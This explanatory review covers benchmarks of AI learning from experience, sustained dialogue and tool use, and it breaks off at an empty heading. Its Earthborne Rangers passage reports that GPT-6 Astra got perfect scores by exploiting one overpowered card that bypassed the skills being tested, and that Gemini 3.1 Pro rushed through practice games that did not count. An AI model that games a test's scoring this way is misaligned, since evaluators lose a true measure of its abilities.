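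Matching the first attempts removes a head start in knowledge, but not differences in skill. A better programmer will do more with the second hour even if the first hour taught them nothing. Newer models turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements, which rules out the explanation that they just submitted more often. However, the trend covers only 18 tasks and two-hour runs, and gains can't keep doubling for long on a scale that ends at 100.

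ARC-AGI-3, the set of interactive puzzles on which GPT-6 Astra's score varied widely with the harness, tests learning within a task over a shorter stretch. The player gets no instructions and must work out what the controls do and how to win, then apply this over several levels. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public tried the puzzles, and that the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. This is a higher standard than the average person's performance, because it excludes people who gave up.

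Models did very badly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the official harness. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, the text it writes for itself before acting. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest messages.

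OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and, instead of discarding history, used compaction, which summarizes the history when it grows too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

GPT-6 Astra's results show the same effect at higher scores. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the adapter retains the model's reasoning and also uses compaction. Across six settings for how much the model reasons, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. Extra reasoning therefore made almost no difference to the score once the model could keep what it had worked out. At the highest setting, Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96%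 of levels.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the 99.9% score and calls the benchmark saturated. With the standard harness, the score is still more than a third of the scale below the maximum. Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. The standard harness tests whether a model can learn when it must decide what to write down, under the same conditions for every developer. The adapter tests how well the model learns with the memory features its developer built. For learning within a task, the adapter seems closer to the human test, because the human players could remember their thoughts between moves. ARC Prize now reports both scores. It also cautions that the puzzles have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations.

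### Carrying lessons to later tasks

A system can master one problem without carrying anything it learned over to the next. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with six tasks, each a sequence of related problems in one setting. The settings are a software project, a database, radio signals, a fictional disease, furniture sales and poker.

A task has to meet three criteria. A new system must score well below the maximum and be unable to close the gap with general knowledge. The problems must share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a database or the habits of an opponent. Earlier problems must also produce feedback that helps with later ones. Asawa and colleagues point out that stringing together questions from ordinary benchmarks wouldn't produce such a task, because test-makers design those questions to be independent. Two or three experts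 in each field also checked whether the task was realistic and whether a system with memory should improve at it.

In the database task, a system answers 40 questions about product reviews. The column names are cryptic ("vrf" marks a verified purchase), and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The system can run up to 15 exploratory queries for each question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of those 15 queries used, so using one query gives 0.93 and using three gives 0.80. A wrong answer scores 0. A system that remembers the layout needs fewer queries on every later question.

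A score that rises over the 40 questions wouldn't prove learning, because the later questions may be easier. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system in two modes, one with its accumulated experience and one in which it meets every problem fresh. The gain on problem t is the difference between the two rewards:

gain_t = reward_t with experience − reward_t without experience

To compare tasks with different scales, they average the rewards over the whole task and divide the difference by the room the system had left to improve:

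normalized gain = (average with − average without) / (maximum − average without)

Suppose one system's average score rises from 0.40 to 0.55, where the maximum is 1. It gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, so its normalized gain is 25%. Another system rises from 0.80 to 0.82, gaining 0.02 of a possible 0.20, which is 10%. The second system scores much higher but has learned less. In an actual run of the database task, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.205 without experience and 0.551 with it, a normalized gain of 43.6%.

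The following table gives results for seven of the twelve systems, averaged over the six tasks. Normalized reward measures final performance on a scale where 0% is GPT-5.4's performance without experience and 100% is the maximum.

| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Normalized reward | Normalized gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
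| Claude Code, one long conversation with compaction | Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves relevant ones | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad that the model edits itself | Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE, which updates a "playbook" after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
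| Notepad that the model edits itself | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |

The best result came from the simplest method, leaving the whole history in the context. Asawa and colleagues conclude that dedicated memory systems do worse. The evidence is good for ACE and the notepad but doubtful for Mem0. With the same model, Mem0 had the same gain as the full history. Its reward was lower, but the difference is within the margins of error (6 points either way for Mem0 and 9 for the full history). The researchers ran each system five times with experience but only once without it, so the margins leave out chance variation in the baseline and may be too narrow.

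Keeping notes can make a system perform worse. In the poker task, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 hands when it treated each hand separately, but only 115 when it had its notepad. A system can also fail to use good notes. In the disease task, one system had relevant evidence from earlier studies in its notes when it reached the fifteenth, but it treated 28 of the 36 patient groups as belonging to some other study and submitted the same three survival figures for all of them.

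A large gain can be misleading. Of the twelve systems in the disease task, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the lowest final score but the largest gain, because its predictions without notes were even worse. A milestone based on gain should therefore also require a minimum final score.

A perfect score on the database task requires answering every question without a single query, which is impossible for anyone who has never seen the database. Even an ideal learner would score below 100%, so 25.4% understates the share of the achievable improvement that the best system captured. Testing people on the same tasks would show by how much, but Asawa and colleagues only asked their experts to review the tasks. Their results also cover only models released up to April 2026.

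### Improving over repeated play

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests learning through repetition with Earthborne Rangers, a board game played mostly with cards. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorized how to play it well. A player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives in the opening segment, which takes an experienced person two to four hours.

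Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) had models play the same segment of a board game 10 or 30 times. The models had the rulebook, a card database and a place for notes, and they knew that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over as many as 30 playthroughs. They scored higher than models from 2025, but they did so from the first game.

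Fatigue was the main tactical problem. It removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day. Random play results in 3.5 per round. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 averaged 2.1, which left them fewer than eight rounds a day to pursue objectives.

The models also explored little, although the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Each used one type of deck in at least half of its practice games. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as possible to reach the ones that counted.

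The first human baseline was only one experienced player's recollection of a near-perfect game, with 20 of the 21 objectives. This showed that a person can master the game, but not how much a newcomer improves in ten attempts. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's current page, describes a better baseline from July and August 2026. Fifteen paid participants with varying experience played through a text interface on the same game engine, and thirteen stayed long enough to be included. The best human score so far is 21.

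Epoch AI also changed its test of whether models can use good advice. In July it gave them a guide with all the tactics and strategy one experienced player could think of, and they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. Epoch AI called this gain modest, since the guide was close to an answer key. It later wrote a more specific guide, with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions, and scores improved more. Some of the original shortfall therefore came from the guide. The models' own note-taking remained a separate weakness, because giving a model advice doesn't test whether it could have worked out that advice itself.

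Since late July, Epoch AI has calculated a learning score that resembles the gain in *Continual Learning Bench*. The score is a model's better result from the last two of ten playthroughs, minus its better result when it has only two playthroughs and must score well immediately. At first, the scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three.

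GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, which summarizes that researcher's reports. The card let Astra bypass fatigue and travel, the parts of the game that Epoch AI most wanted to test. The best human participant had found the same trick. Finding it was arguably a real achievement, but a benchmark that depends on one discovery is a poor measure of gradual improvement. In September, Epoch AI banned the card after checking that several other models scored about the same without it.

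The July finding no longer describes the best models. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Comparing them with people is complicated because Epoch AI measures people's improvement differently. A person can play the game for the first time only once, so Epoch AI subtracts the better of a person's first two scores from the better of their last two. People knew that their early games wouldn't count and may not have tried as hard in them, which would make their improvement look larger.

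It is also unclear how far the models' improvement extends beyond this game. In July, Epoch AI thought that training on similar games could plausibly raise scores and that AI companies probably hadn't made such training a priority, though they may have since. Models also improved within months at Slay the Spire, a card-based video game, from barely winning to winning over 90% of games at the easiest setting.

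The poker task in *Continual Learning Bench* fits the earlier results. The opponents follow fixed rules that a player can exploit, and one never folds. Yet five of the twelve systems won less with experience than without it. Claude Code's winnings rose the most, by about 7% of its headroom, compared with 65% in the sales task. Both game tests suggest that systems from the first half of 2026 could reuse facts and data more easily than improve their tactics.

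### Dropping lessons that have gone stale

Halfway through the database task, after question 20, the database changes without warning. Electronics gets a new column of updated prices, but the old price column stays. One table gets a new name ending in "legacy" and loses some rows, while a replacement appears elsewhere. The dates of musical-instrument reviews move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the original entries disappear.

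Some of these changes are easier to notice than others. A query that uses the old table name produces an error, but one that uses the old price column returns a believable, outdated number. Asawa and colleagues found that systems commonly kept early mistaken beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

Each system's gain after such a change is split into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem, when the system has only its old experience to rely on. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow, once feedback is available. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stability. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability, so they apparently learned each new situation mostly from scratch.

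Neither part isolates the ability to discard a false belief. A system that forgot everything would have a stability of zero, and so might one whose useful memories helped as much as its outdated ones hurt. A more direct test would start a fresh copy of the system at question 21 and compare it with the copy that had answered the first 20 questions. If the experienced copy did worse, its old lessons would be hurting its performance more than helping it.

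Systems can also discard lessons too readily. In the sales task, one system decided that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. A round later it decided that it had underestimated demand, and forecast growth to 580 a year by 2040. Its overall score was 0.945 out of 1 before the first revision and 0.936 after it, so there had been little to correct. A test that rewarded only quick adaptation would encourage this kind of overreaction.

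An outside auditor, Generality Labs, found a related weakness in note-taking among agents playing the board game Earthborne Rangers. The agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. Generality Labs suggested forcing the agents to reorganize their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it considers organizing notes part of the ability it wants to measure. That choice is reasonable, though it means a low score may reflect poorly organized notes more than an inability to learn.

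### Why the results diverge

*EdgeBench* and the first Earthborne Rangers report appeared within a week of each other in July 2026, and both tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The models' scores rose throughout a 12-hour run in *EdgeBench* but were flat over 30 games of Earthborne Rangers.

The results conflict partly because *EdgeBench* plots the best score so far, while Epoch AI looked at the score of each game. If a player scores 4, 6, 5, 8 and 3 in five games, the scores show no trend, but the best score so far goes 4, 6, 6, 8, 8. If Epoch AI had plotted the best score so far, its models would probably have seemed to improve as well.

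Continuous runs beat restarts in *EdgeBench*, and the scoring rule can't explain the difference because both used the best score. What carried over from one attempt to the next probably matters more. An *EdgeBench* agent that fixes a bug keeps the better program even if it forgets how it fixed it. In Earthborne Rangers, the board resets after every game, so the player has to reproduce the improvement from notes and summaries.

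The agent in the gravitational-wave task also got more feedback, with 224 evaluations in 12 hours and separate scores for each component. A player of Earthborne Rangers has far fewer games to learn from and must work out which of several hundred decisions caused a poor result. The game is also less familiar to models. Much of *EdgeBench* involves programming, which developers train their models on heavily, and Epoch AI interpreted its own result as a sign that models remain limited by what they were trained on.

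A difference in harness is a less likely explanation. Epoch AI used a simple harness, but it also tried Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and saw no significant improvement. Those trials were informal, however, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how much a harness can limit a model's score. Epoch AI also later found that starting compaction at a different point changed some models' scores by one to three objectives.

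No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. The scoring rule and the surviving work product are enough to resolve the contradiction, because they mean the two benchmarks measured different abilities. *EdgeBench* shows that a model can keep improving a piece of work, but the same models did not become better players in the July board-game test.

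*Continual Learning Bench* falls between the two. Each problem is new and its score can go down, as in the board game Earthborne Rangers, but many of the lessons are facts that fit on one line, such as which column holds the price. This may be why the systems tested on it made moderate gains, while other systems made none at Earthborne Rangers in the same months.

### An ordered set of learning milestones

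These tests support a series of milestones in which the system gets less and less help from what it keeps. At first it keeps its full reasoning or its unfinished work. Later it has only a record of earlier problems, then only its own notes on a game that resets, and finally a memory that is partly wrong. The pass marks below are illustrative.

| Milestone | Test and pass mark | Best evidence so far |
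|---|---|---|
| 1. Works out an unfamiliar environment while using it | At least 95% on unseen ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, with the harness named | GPT-6 Astra: 99.9% with its reasoning kept, 62.7% with notes alone |
| 2. Builds on its own work in a long task | One 12-hour run beats the best of six two-hour restarts by at least 5 points | Opus 4.8: ahead by 6.9 points on 17 *EdgeBench* tasks |
| 3. Carries lessons to new problems | Normalized gain of at least 20% on *Continual Learning Bench*, and a final score above GPT-5.4's without experience | Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history: gain of 25.4%, reward of 22.3% |
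| 4. Becomes more skilled through practice | At least three more objectives in Earthborne Rangers with ten playthroughs than with two, using only its own notes and summaries | Opus 5.5: five more objectives in one setting |
| 5. Drops stale lessons and keeps sound ones | After an unannounced change, an experienced copy does at least as well as a fresh copy on facts that changed, and better on facts that did not | No direct comparison; the stability scores come closest |

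The order reflects how much support the system has. A system can reach the milestones in a different order, as with the levels in Mikolov and colleagues' roadmap, so each one needs its own result.

The evidence in the table also comes from four different models in different harnesses. To support a general claim that a system learns from experience, testers would have to run one version of one model on all five tests, with the same method of retaining experience. They should repeat the baseline runs as often as the other runs. A sixth milestone, learning as much as a person does, would require people to take the same tests and testers to calculate their improvement in the same way. For Earthborne Rangers, testers could approximate this by having one group of newcomers play two games and another group play ten, then comparing the groups' final scores.

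## Experiments on sustained dialogue

Holding a long conversation takes several abilities that can fail separately. Suppose a couple plan their wedding with an AI assistant. It might tell them that the hall holds 120 people and, an hour later, that it holds 90. It might order dinner for 80 after they have cut the guest list to 60. It might chat about flowers but never get them to choose a date. Or it might make none of these mistakes but be so dull that they give up after ten minutes. These are failures of coherence, memory, goal pursuit and interest, and a single score for "conversation" would not show which of them occurred.

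*A Desideratum for Conversational Agents* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "state tracking" for keeping an up-to-date record of what the user has said and wants. A restaurant assistant, for example, should make a booking only once its record contains a date, a time and a type of food. The paper lists reasoning over long conversations among the field's unsolved problems.

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) set a very demanding standard for dialogue. A machine must hold convincing spoken conversations of any length, without its human partner ever needing to make the special effort that people make for machines. It must do more than react to questions, and it must see its partner, because a gesture or an expression can change what a sentence means.

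Landgrebe and Smith argued that no computer could sustain a dialogue. Many mathematical models of processes over time assume that each step depends only on the one before it, but a remark in round 7 of a conversation may refer back to round 3 and remind the listener of an experience the speaker knows nothing about. They also thought human conversation was too varied for any set of training data to cover.

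This argument is now much weaker for short typed chats. A large language model bases each word on all of the earlier conversation that fits in its context, and judges in the five-minute Turing test usually picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person. The standard is still useful as the upper end of a scale. No finite test can confirm "any length", but testers can fix a length and count how often the person has to repeat, rephrase or correct something. They would need the same count for two people talking, since people also misunderstand each other.

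### Twenty minutes with a socialbot

The best-known attempt to set a milestone for long conversation is the Alexa Prize, which Amazon launched in 2016. University teams built "socialbots" that chatted aloud with owners of Amazon's Alexa devices about films, sport, news and other popular topics. The target was a coherent and engaging 20-minute conversation rated at least 4 out of 5.

Amazon's *SocialBot Grand Challenge Rules* for the fifth contest, held in 2022 and 2023, set two pass marks. To earn its university a $1 million research grant, the winning socialbot needed a composite score of 4.0 or more, and at least two-thirds of its conversations in the final had to last 20 minutes. People called interactors talked to the socialbots while judges, who did not know which socialbot they were hearing, rated qualities such as relevance, coherence and interest. Amazon could also include the public's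 earlier ratings, which together would count as much as one judge's.

In the first final, in 2017, the interactors kept talking until two of the three judges had pressed a stop button, according to *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020), so conversation length depended on the judges' patience rather than the interactor's. The University of Washington's Sounding Board won with an average rating of 3.17 and duration of 10 minutes 22 seconds. The 2018 winner, Gunrock, scored 3.1 and lasted 9 minutes 59 seconds.

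Emory University's Emora came closest on ratings, with 3.81 in 2020, while Stanford came second with 3.17. Emory University's *Emory team makes finals in Amazon’s Alexa Prize for artificial intelligence* (2021) notes that no team that year reached 4.0 with the final judges. The 2021 winner, Alquist from Czech Technical University, had a lower rating of 3.28, but its conversations averaged 14 minutes 14 seconds, about 70% of the target time. Its team leader, Jakub Konrád, told Amazon that the biggest hurdle was leading a long and meaningful conversation with a stranger. In 2023 a team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, won the fifth contest, and Amazon Science reported that again no team had met the target.

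The ratings did not rise steadily, although the technology improved a great deal. By 2023 the teams were using large language models, and their socialbots could discuss more topics than earlier ones. Yet *Advancing Open Domain Dialog* (Johnston, Flagg and colleagues, 2023), the organizers' own account, reports lower ratings across the board than in 2021. It attributes the drop to higher expectations among users who had by then encountered chatbots such as ChatGPT. Larger models also made the socialbots slower to answer, and users rated them lower for the delays.

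A rating of 4.0 was therefore probably harder to earn in 2023 than in 2017. Amazon could have anchored the scale by having judges also rate some conversations between two people, without telling them which ones these were. A stranger making small talk on the telephone for 20 minutes might not score 4.0.

Duration is also an imperfect measure, because a system can prolong a conversation without improving it. Amazon reserved the right to restrict runs of jokes and quiz questions for this reason. XiaoIce's developers at Microsoft tried to maximize the chatbot's number of turns per session, but Landgrebe and Smith doubted that the resulting behaviour would impress people.

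### Remembering and revising

The socialbots usually talked to each user only once. Two benchmarks from 2024, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, test memory across many conversations. To make LoCoMo, researchers had language models play pairs of acquaintances with invented life histories, and people then checked and edited the dialogues. A dialogue averages about 300 turns over up to 35 sessions. The system under test then answers questions about it. Some answers are in a single remark, while others require the system to combine information from several sessions or work out when something happened. A few questions have no answer in the dialogue, and the system should decline to answer them.

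LongMemEval contains 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. It scores five abilities separately: finding a stated fact, combining facts from different sessions, reasoning about dates, recognizing that a fact has changed, and declining to answer when the chats don't contain the answer. If a user says in March that she lives in Leeds and in June that she has moved to York, a system that answers "Leeds" in July has stored the fact but failed to revise it. In the original tests, assistants and long-context models were about 30% less accurate when they had to find the facts in a long chat history. These were 2024 systems, so the figure is a poor guide to how current ones perform.

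A high score on either benchmark doesn't show that a system can store anything. The shorter version of LongMemEval has histories of about 115,000 tokens, and a model with a context window of one million tokens can reread the whole history before every answer. Hendrycks and colleagues would call that a contortion, but Burnell and colleagues would accept it as memory if it worked. People setting a milestone can avoid this disagreement by using a history too long for the context window, as the longer version of LongMemEval does for most models, and by naming the memory software in the harness.

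Both benchmarks also make recall easier by using direct questions about the fact. In ordinary conversation, the woman in York would ask for a good dentist instead of asking where she lives, and the assistant would have to realize that her address matters.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A model also needs to remember the conversation within a single task, because people seldom state everything they want at the start. Someone may ask for a restaurant, then mention that there will be six people, then that one of them uses a wheelchair. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects a model's work. They split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them over several turns. They then compared the work of 15 models in these conversations with the same models' work from a single complete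 message.

Performance fell by 30% to 40% on average, and the strongest models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, lost about as much as small ones like Llama 3.1-8B. In a control condition, the models received all the pieces together in one message. Scores fell much less there, so most of the drop came from spreading the pieces over several turns rather than from information lost in splitting them. Models tended to guess at a full answer before they had all the requirements, and then to build on that guess even when later pieces contradicted it. Giving them more computation for reasoning did not solve the problem on its own.

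Laban and colleagues ran each task many times and split the loss into a fall in aptitude and a rise in unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th-percentile score across the runs, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. *SeDT* (2026), a later paper about making multi-turn conversation more reliable, puts the fall in aptitude at 16% and the rise in unreliability at 112%.

As a hypothetical example of how these changes differ, suppose a model with complete instructions scores 95 on a good run and 70 on a bad one, a gap of 25. A 16% fall brings the good run down to about 80. A 112% rise widens the gap to 53, which puts the bad run at about 27. The model can still do the task, but a user can no longer rely on it. Its pass@k score, which requires only one success in k attempts, would barely change, while its pass^k score, which requires every attempt to succeed, would collapse.

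It is less clear how far the result applies to current models. *SeDT* still treated the problem as unsolved in May 2026, but its figure for the drop comes from the 2025 experiment. Rerunning the same six tasks on a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra would give better evidence than either paper. The result also depends on the simulated user. A real person who sees a wrong draft may object at once or start again with a full list of requirements, and either response would probably help the model recover.

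### Pursuing a goal

A model that receives an instruction in pieces only has to work out what the user wants, but in a negotiation it has a goal of its own and the other person may resist. In November 2026, Chen, Lin and colleagues tested whether models could handle such conversations better by treating them as a kind of tool use (*Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*).

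In an ordinary chat, the partner's replies reach the model as user messages, and the harness discards the model's private reasoning after each turn. Chen and colleagues instead had the model speak only through tool calls, and returned the partner's replies as tool results. The conversation then resembles a single long task, and the model's earlier reasoning stays in its context. They did not train the model further or change the goals or permitted actions.

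The experiments used two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, in 15,678 simulated conversations. In some, the model had a private goal in an awkward social situation, such as persuading a reluctant friend to come on a weekend trip. In others, it comforted a distressed person, asked somebody to give part of a $2 payment to charity, or bargained over second-hand goods.

The bargaining score compares the agreed price p with the buyer's target price b and the midpoint m between the two sides' targets:

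margin = (m − p) / (m − b)

If the buyer hopes to pay $80 and the seller hopes for $120, the midpoint of $100 scores 0 for the buyer, $90 scores 0.5 and $80 scores 1. Failing to agree also scores 0. The table gives Qwen's average results.

| Outcome | Chat without reasoning | Chat with reasoning | Chat with earlier reasoning kept | Tool format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social goals (out of 10) | 7.92 | 8.19 | 8.01 | 8.66 |
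| Emotional support (out of 4) | 1.47 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.90 |
| Donation (out of $2) | $0.63 | $0.68 | $0.67 | $0.76 |
| Bargaining margin | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

DeepSeek also did best with the tool format on all four measures, though its average donation rose only from $0.67 to $0.69, which is within the variation between repeats.

The fourth column is the most informative. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, models did far better when they could keep their reasoning between moves. Here, keeping their reasoning in an ordinary chat helped only with bargaining, and only slightly. The format seems to matter more, perhaps because developers train models heavily to pursue goals through tools. Chen and colleagues did not test that explanation directly. Repeating the comparison with a model that had little training in tool use could test it.

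Judging from transcripts, the tool format seems to have changed how the model bargained and gave emotional support. In one scenario, the model's role is to buy some tile for about $14. With the tool format, it opened below that price in 10 of 30 conversations, then raised its offer and always got a deal, at $14.50 to $16. In ordinary chat with reasoning, it opened low only twice and walked away both times. In three emotional-support scenarios, the model drew out new information in 13 of 18 conversations with the tool format, compared with 2 of 18 in each kind of ordinary chat. Chen and colleagues picked these scenarios because the tool format had helped there, so the counts illustrate the improvement but don't measure how common it is.

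The bargaining result is the most convincing of the four, because it is large and prices can be measured without a judge. The social scores are weaker evidence, since GPT-4o both played the other person and graded the conversation. The emotional-support grader gave empathy an average score of exactly 3.00 in every condition, which suggests that it could not distinguish good empathy from adequate empathy. Those conversations also had only five replies from the model, too few to count as sustained dialogue. In the charity scenario, each conversation ended as soon as the partner named a donation. A model that suggested a small amount "to start with" therefore had no chance to ask for more, whereas a person might have given more later.

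### The arithmetic of length

A system's performance over five turns is a poor guide to its performance over 200, because small error rates add up. Suppose a system stays consistent with everything said so far in 99.5% of its turns, and that errors are independent. Its chance of completing n turns without an error is then 0.995ⁿ, which is 90% for 20 turns and 37% for 200. To have a 90% chance over 200 turns, it would need to cut its error rate to about a tenth, from 0.5% of turns to 0.05%.

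The early socialbots fell far short of this. *Conversational AI* (2018), an account of the first Alexa Prize, reports that trained analysts judged 11.21% of the finalists' responses incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate shortly before the final. With one response per turn, a typical conversation of 11 turns had about a 27% chance of containing no such response. At the same pace, a 20-minute conversation would have about 117 turns and less than a one in a million chance of containing none. Judges still listened to the winner for ten minutes on average, so people evidently forgive many errors. For most purposes, measuring how quickly a system recovers from an error is more useful than measuring whether it ever makes one.

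Real errors are probably not independent, so the true figure can be higher or lower than 37%. Errors may cluster in difficult conversations. If a system makes errors in 5% of turns in one conversation out of ten and none in the rest, it still gets 99.5% of turns right on average, but about 90% of its 200-turn conversations will have no errors.

Errors may also become more frequent as a conversation goes on. Each new statement has to agree with all the earlier ones, and the number of pairs that could conflict grows from 190 at 20 statements to 19,900 at 200. Laban and colleagues also found that a wrong guess can lead to further mistakes. If the error rate per turn is 0.5% for the first 100 turns and 1.5% for the next 100, the chance of a flawless 200-turn conversation is 13%. A tester who saw only the first 100 turns would predict 37%. The safest course is to run full-length conversations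 and report the error rate for each stretch.

### Longer Turing tests

Longer tests also appeal to people who find the five-minute Turing test too easy. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass a much longer version by 2029. Three judges each interview four candidates by text, one computer and three people. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

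A judge with two hours has time to check for learning, which most judges in the five-minute test did not do, and for consistency, for example by asking about a detail of a childhood story 90 minutes after hearing it. But the extra time helps only if judges use it well, and fifteen-minute chats gave much the same result as five-minute ones. The bet would test more if its rules told judges to include some of these checks.

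Even a two-hour interview is a weak test of memory. Two people who take turns typing at 40 words a minute produce about 5,000 words in that time, and a current model can keep all of them in its context. Spreading the interview over several days, with enough other conversation in between to overflow the context, would make it harder for a machine but not much harder for a person.

Three judges is also a very small panel. If a machine has a 30% chance of fooling any one judge, it has about a 22% chance of fooling at least two of the three. The ranking rule makes a lucky pass less likely, but a larger panel would be more reliable. The five-minute study had 284 participants. Recruiting that many people for eight hours each would be expensive, which is the main practical argument for shorter tests or simulated partners.

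### Simulated partners, real people and two kinds of score

Simulated users are cheap and behave the same way with every system, so Chen and colleagues could give each format the same partners with the same instructions thousands of times. A simulated user doesn't get bored unless programmed to. It can therefore help test coherence, memory and goal pursuit, but it provides very little evidence of whether a system can hold a person's interest.

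Real users do leave, and that distorts the evidence in a different way. They started over a million conversations in the first Alexa Prize, but the finalists' median conversation lasted less than two minutes, and only one in ten lasted longer than about eight. The long conversations came from people who enjoyed themselves enough to stay, so late turns in such data will look better than they would if everyone had stayed. Results can also depend on who is talking to the bot. Konrád said that his team's socialbots had usually done better with ordinary customers than with the interactors in the finals, until the team won in 2021.

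User ratings and fact checks measure different things. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) reports that Alexa users answered the question "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" after each conversation. Their answers are a reasonable measure of interest, but a user can enjoy a confident falsehood or resent a correct answer that arrives late. The 2017 finalists raised their average rating to 3.45 while about one response in nine was still faulty. An assistant that discusses medicines needs a limit on factual errors regardless of its ratings, while a companion for casual chat needs both good ratings and accuracy.

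Ratings are more useful for comparing two systems when the same people rate both. Johnston and colleagues found average ratings noisy, partly because one user's 4 may be another's 3, so they also counted how many of the people who had rated both of two socialbots preferred each one. If people were equally likely to prefer either socialbot, 100 of them would split 60–40 or more unevenly about 6% of the time. This method cannot show whether either socialbot is good.

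## Experiments on tool use

For an AI system, a tool is any outside program it can operate, such as a calculator, a search engine, a customer database or a whole desktop computer. Using one takes several steps, and each can go wrong. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to move Thursday's meeting with a supplier and tell everyone. The assistant has to recognize that it needs a tool, choose the calendar over the email archive, and enter the right meeting and date. It has to check who is free before it moves the meeting, and notify people only after the meeting has been moved. If the calendar rejects the new time, the assistant has to find another one instead of reporting success.

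Burnell and colleagues list tool use under generation, the faculty that covers how well a system carries out an action. They place deciding which action to attempt under reasoning and planning, and picking up a new tool framework under learning, so their cognitive profile has no single score for tool use. Benchmarks instead separate tool use by the size of the task. Tests of single function calls check whether a system recognizes when it needs a tool, chooses the right one and gives it the right inputs. Questions that require tools also test whether it can order several calls. In service tasks, it must also deal with a customer and follow a set of rules. Whole-computer tasks are so long that it also has to notice and repair its own errors.

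### Single function calls

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard in 2024. The model receives a request and descriptions of one or more functions, and replies with a call. If a user asks for the temperature in Oslo in Celsius, the right call might name a weather function and supply the city "Oslo" and the unit "celsius". For most single calls, the scorer checks the function's name and each input against a list of accepted answers, without running the call. An answer with "fahrenheit" fails, and so does one that leaves out the city. In some items, none of the functions fits the request, and the right response is to make no call.

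The current version gives these basic skills less than a third of the weight. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office work, describes 5,106 scored items. Single calls to functions written for the test, single calls to functions contributed by users, and items where no function fits count for 10% each. Conversations over several turns count for 30%, and longer tasks such as web research count for 40%. A model that scored 95% on each of the basic categories, 60% on conversations and 50% on longer tasks would get 66.5 overall, and that total would not show that its single calls were nearly perfect. A model that never called a function would presumably still get 10 points for the items where no function fits. For a milestone about correct calls, the category scores are more useful than the total.

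Deciding whether to use a tool is harder on a real desktop, because an agent can often do the same job by clicking. OSWorld-MCP (2025) gives agents both options and reports their tool invocation and task completion rates separately. Two systems from 2025, Agent-S2.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, had the same invocation rate of 30.0%, but Agent-S2.5 completed 42.1% of the tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 35.3%.

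### Questions that need tools

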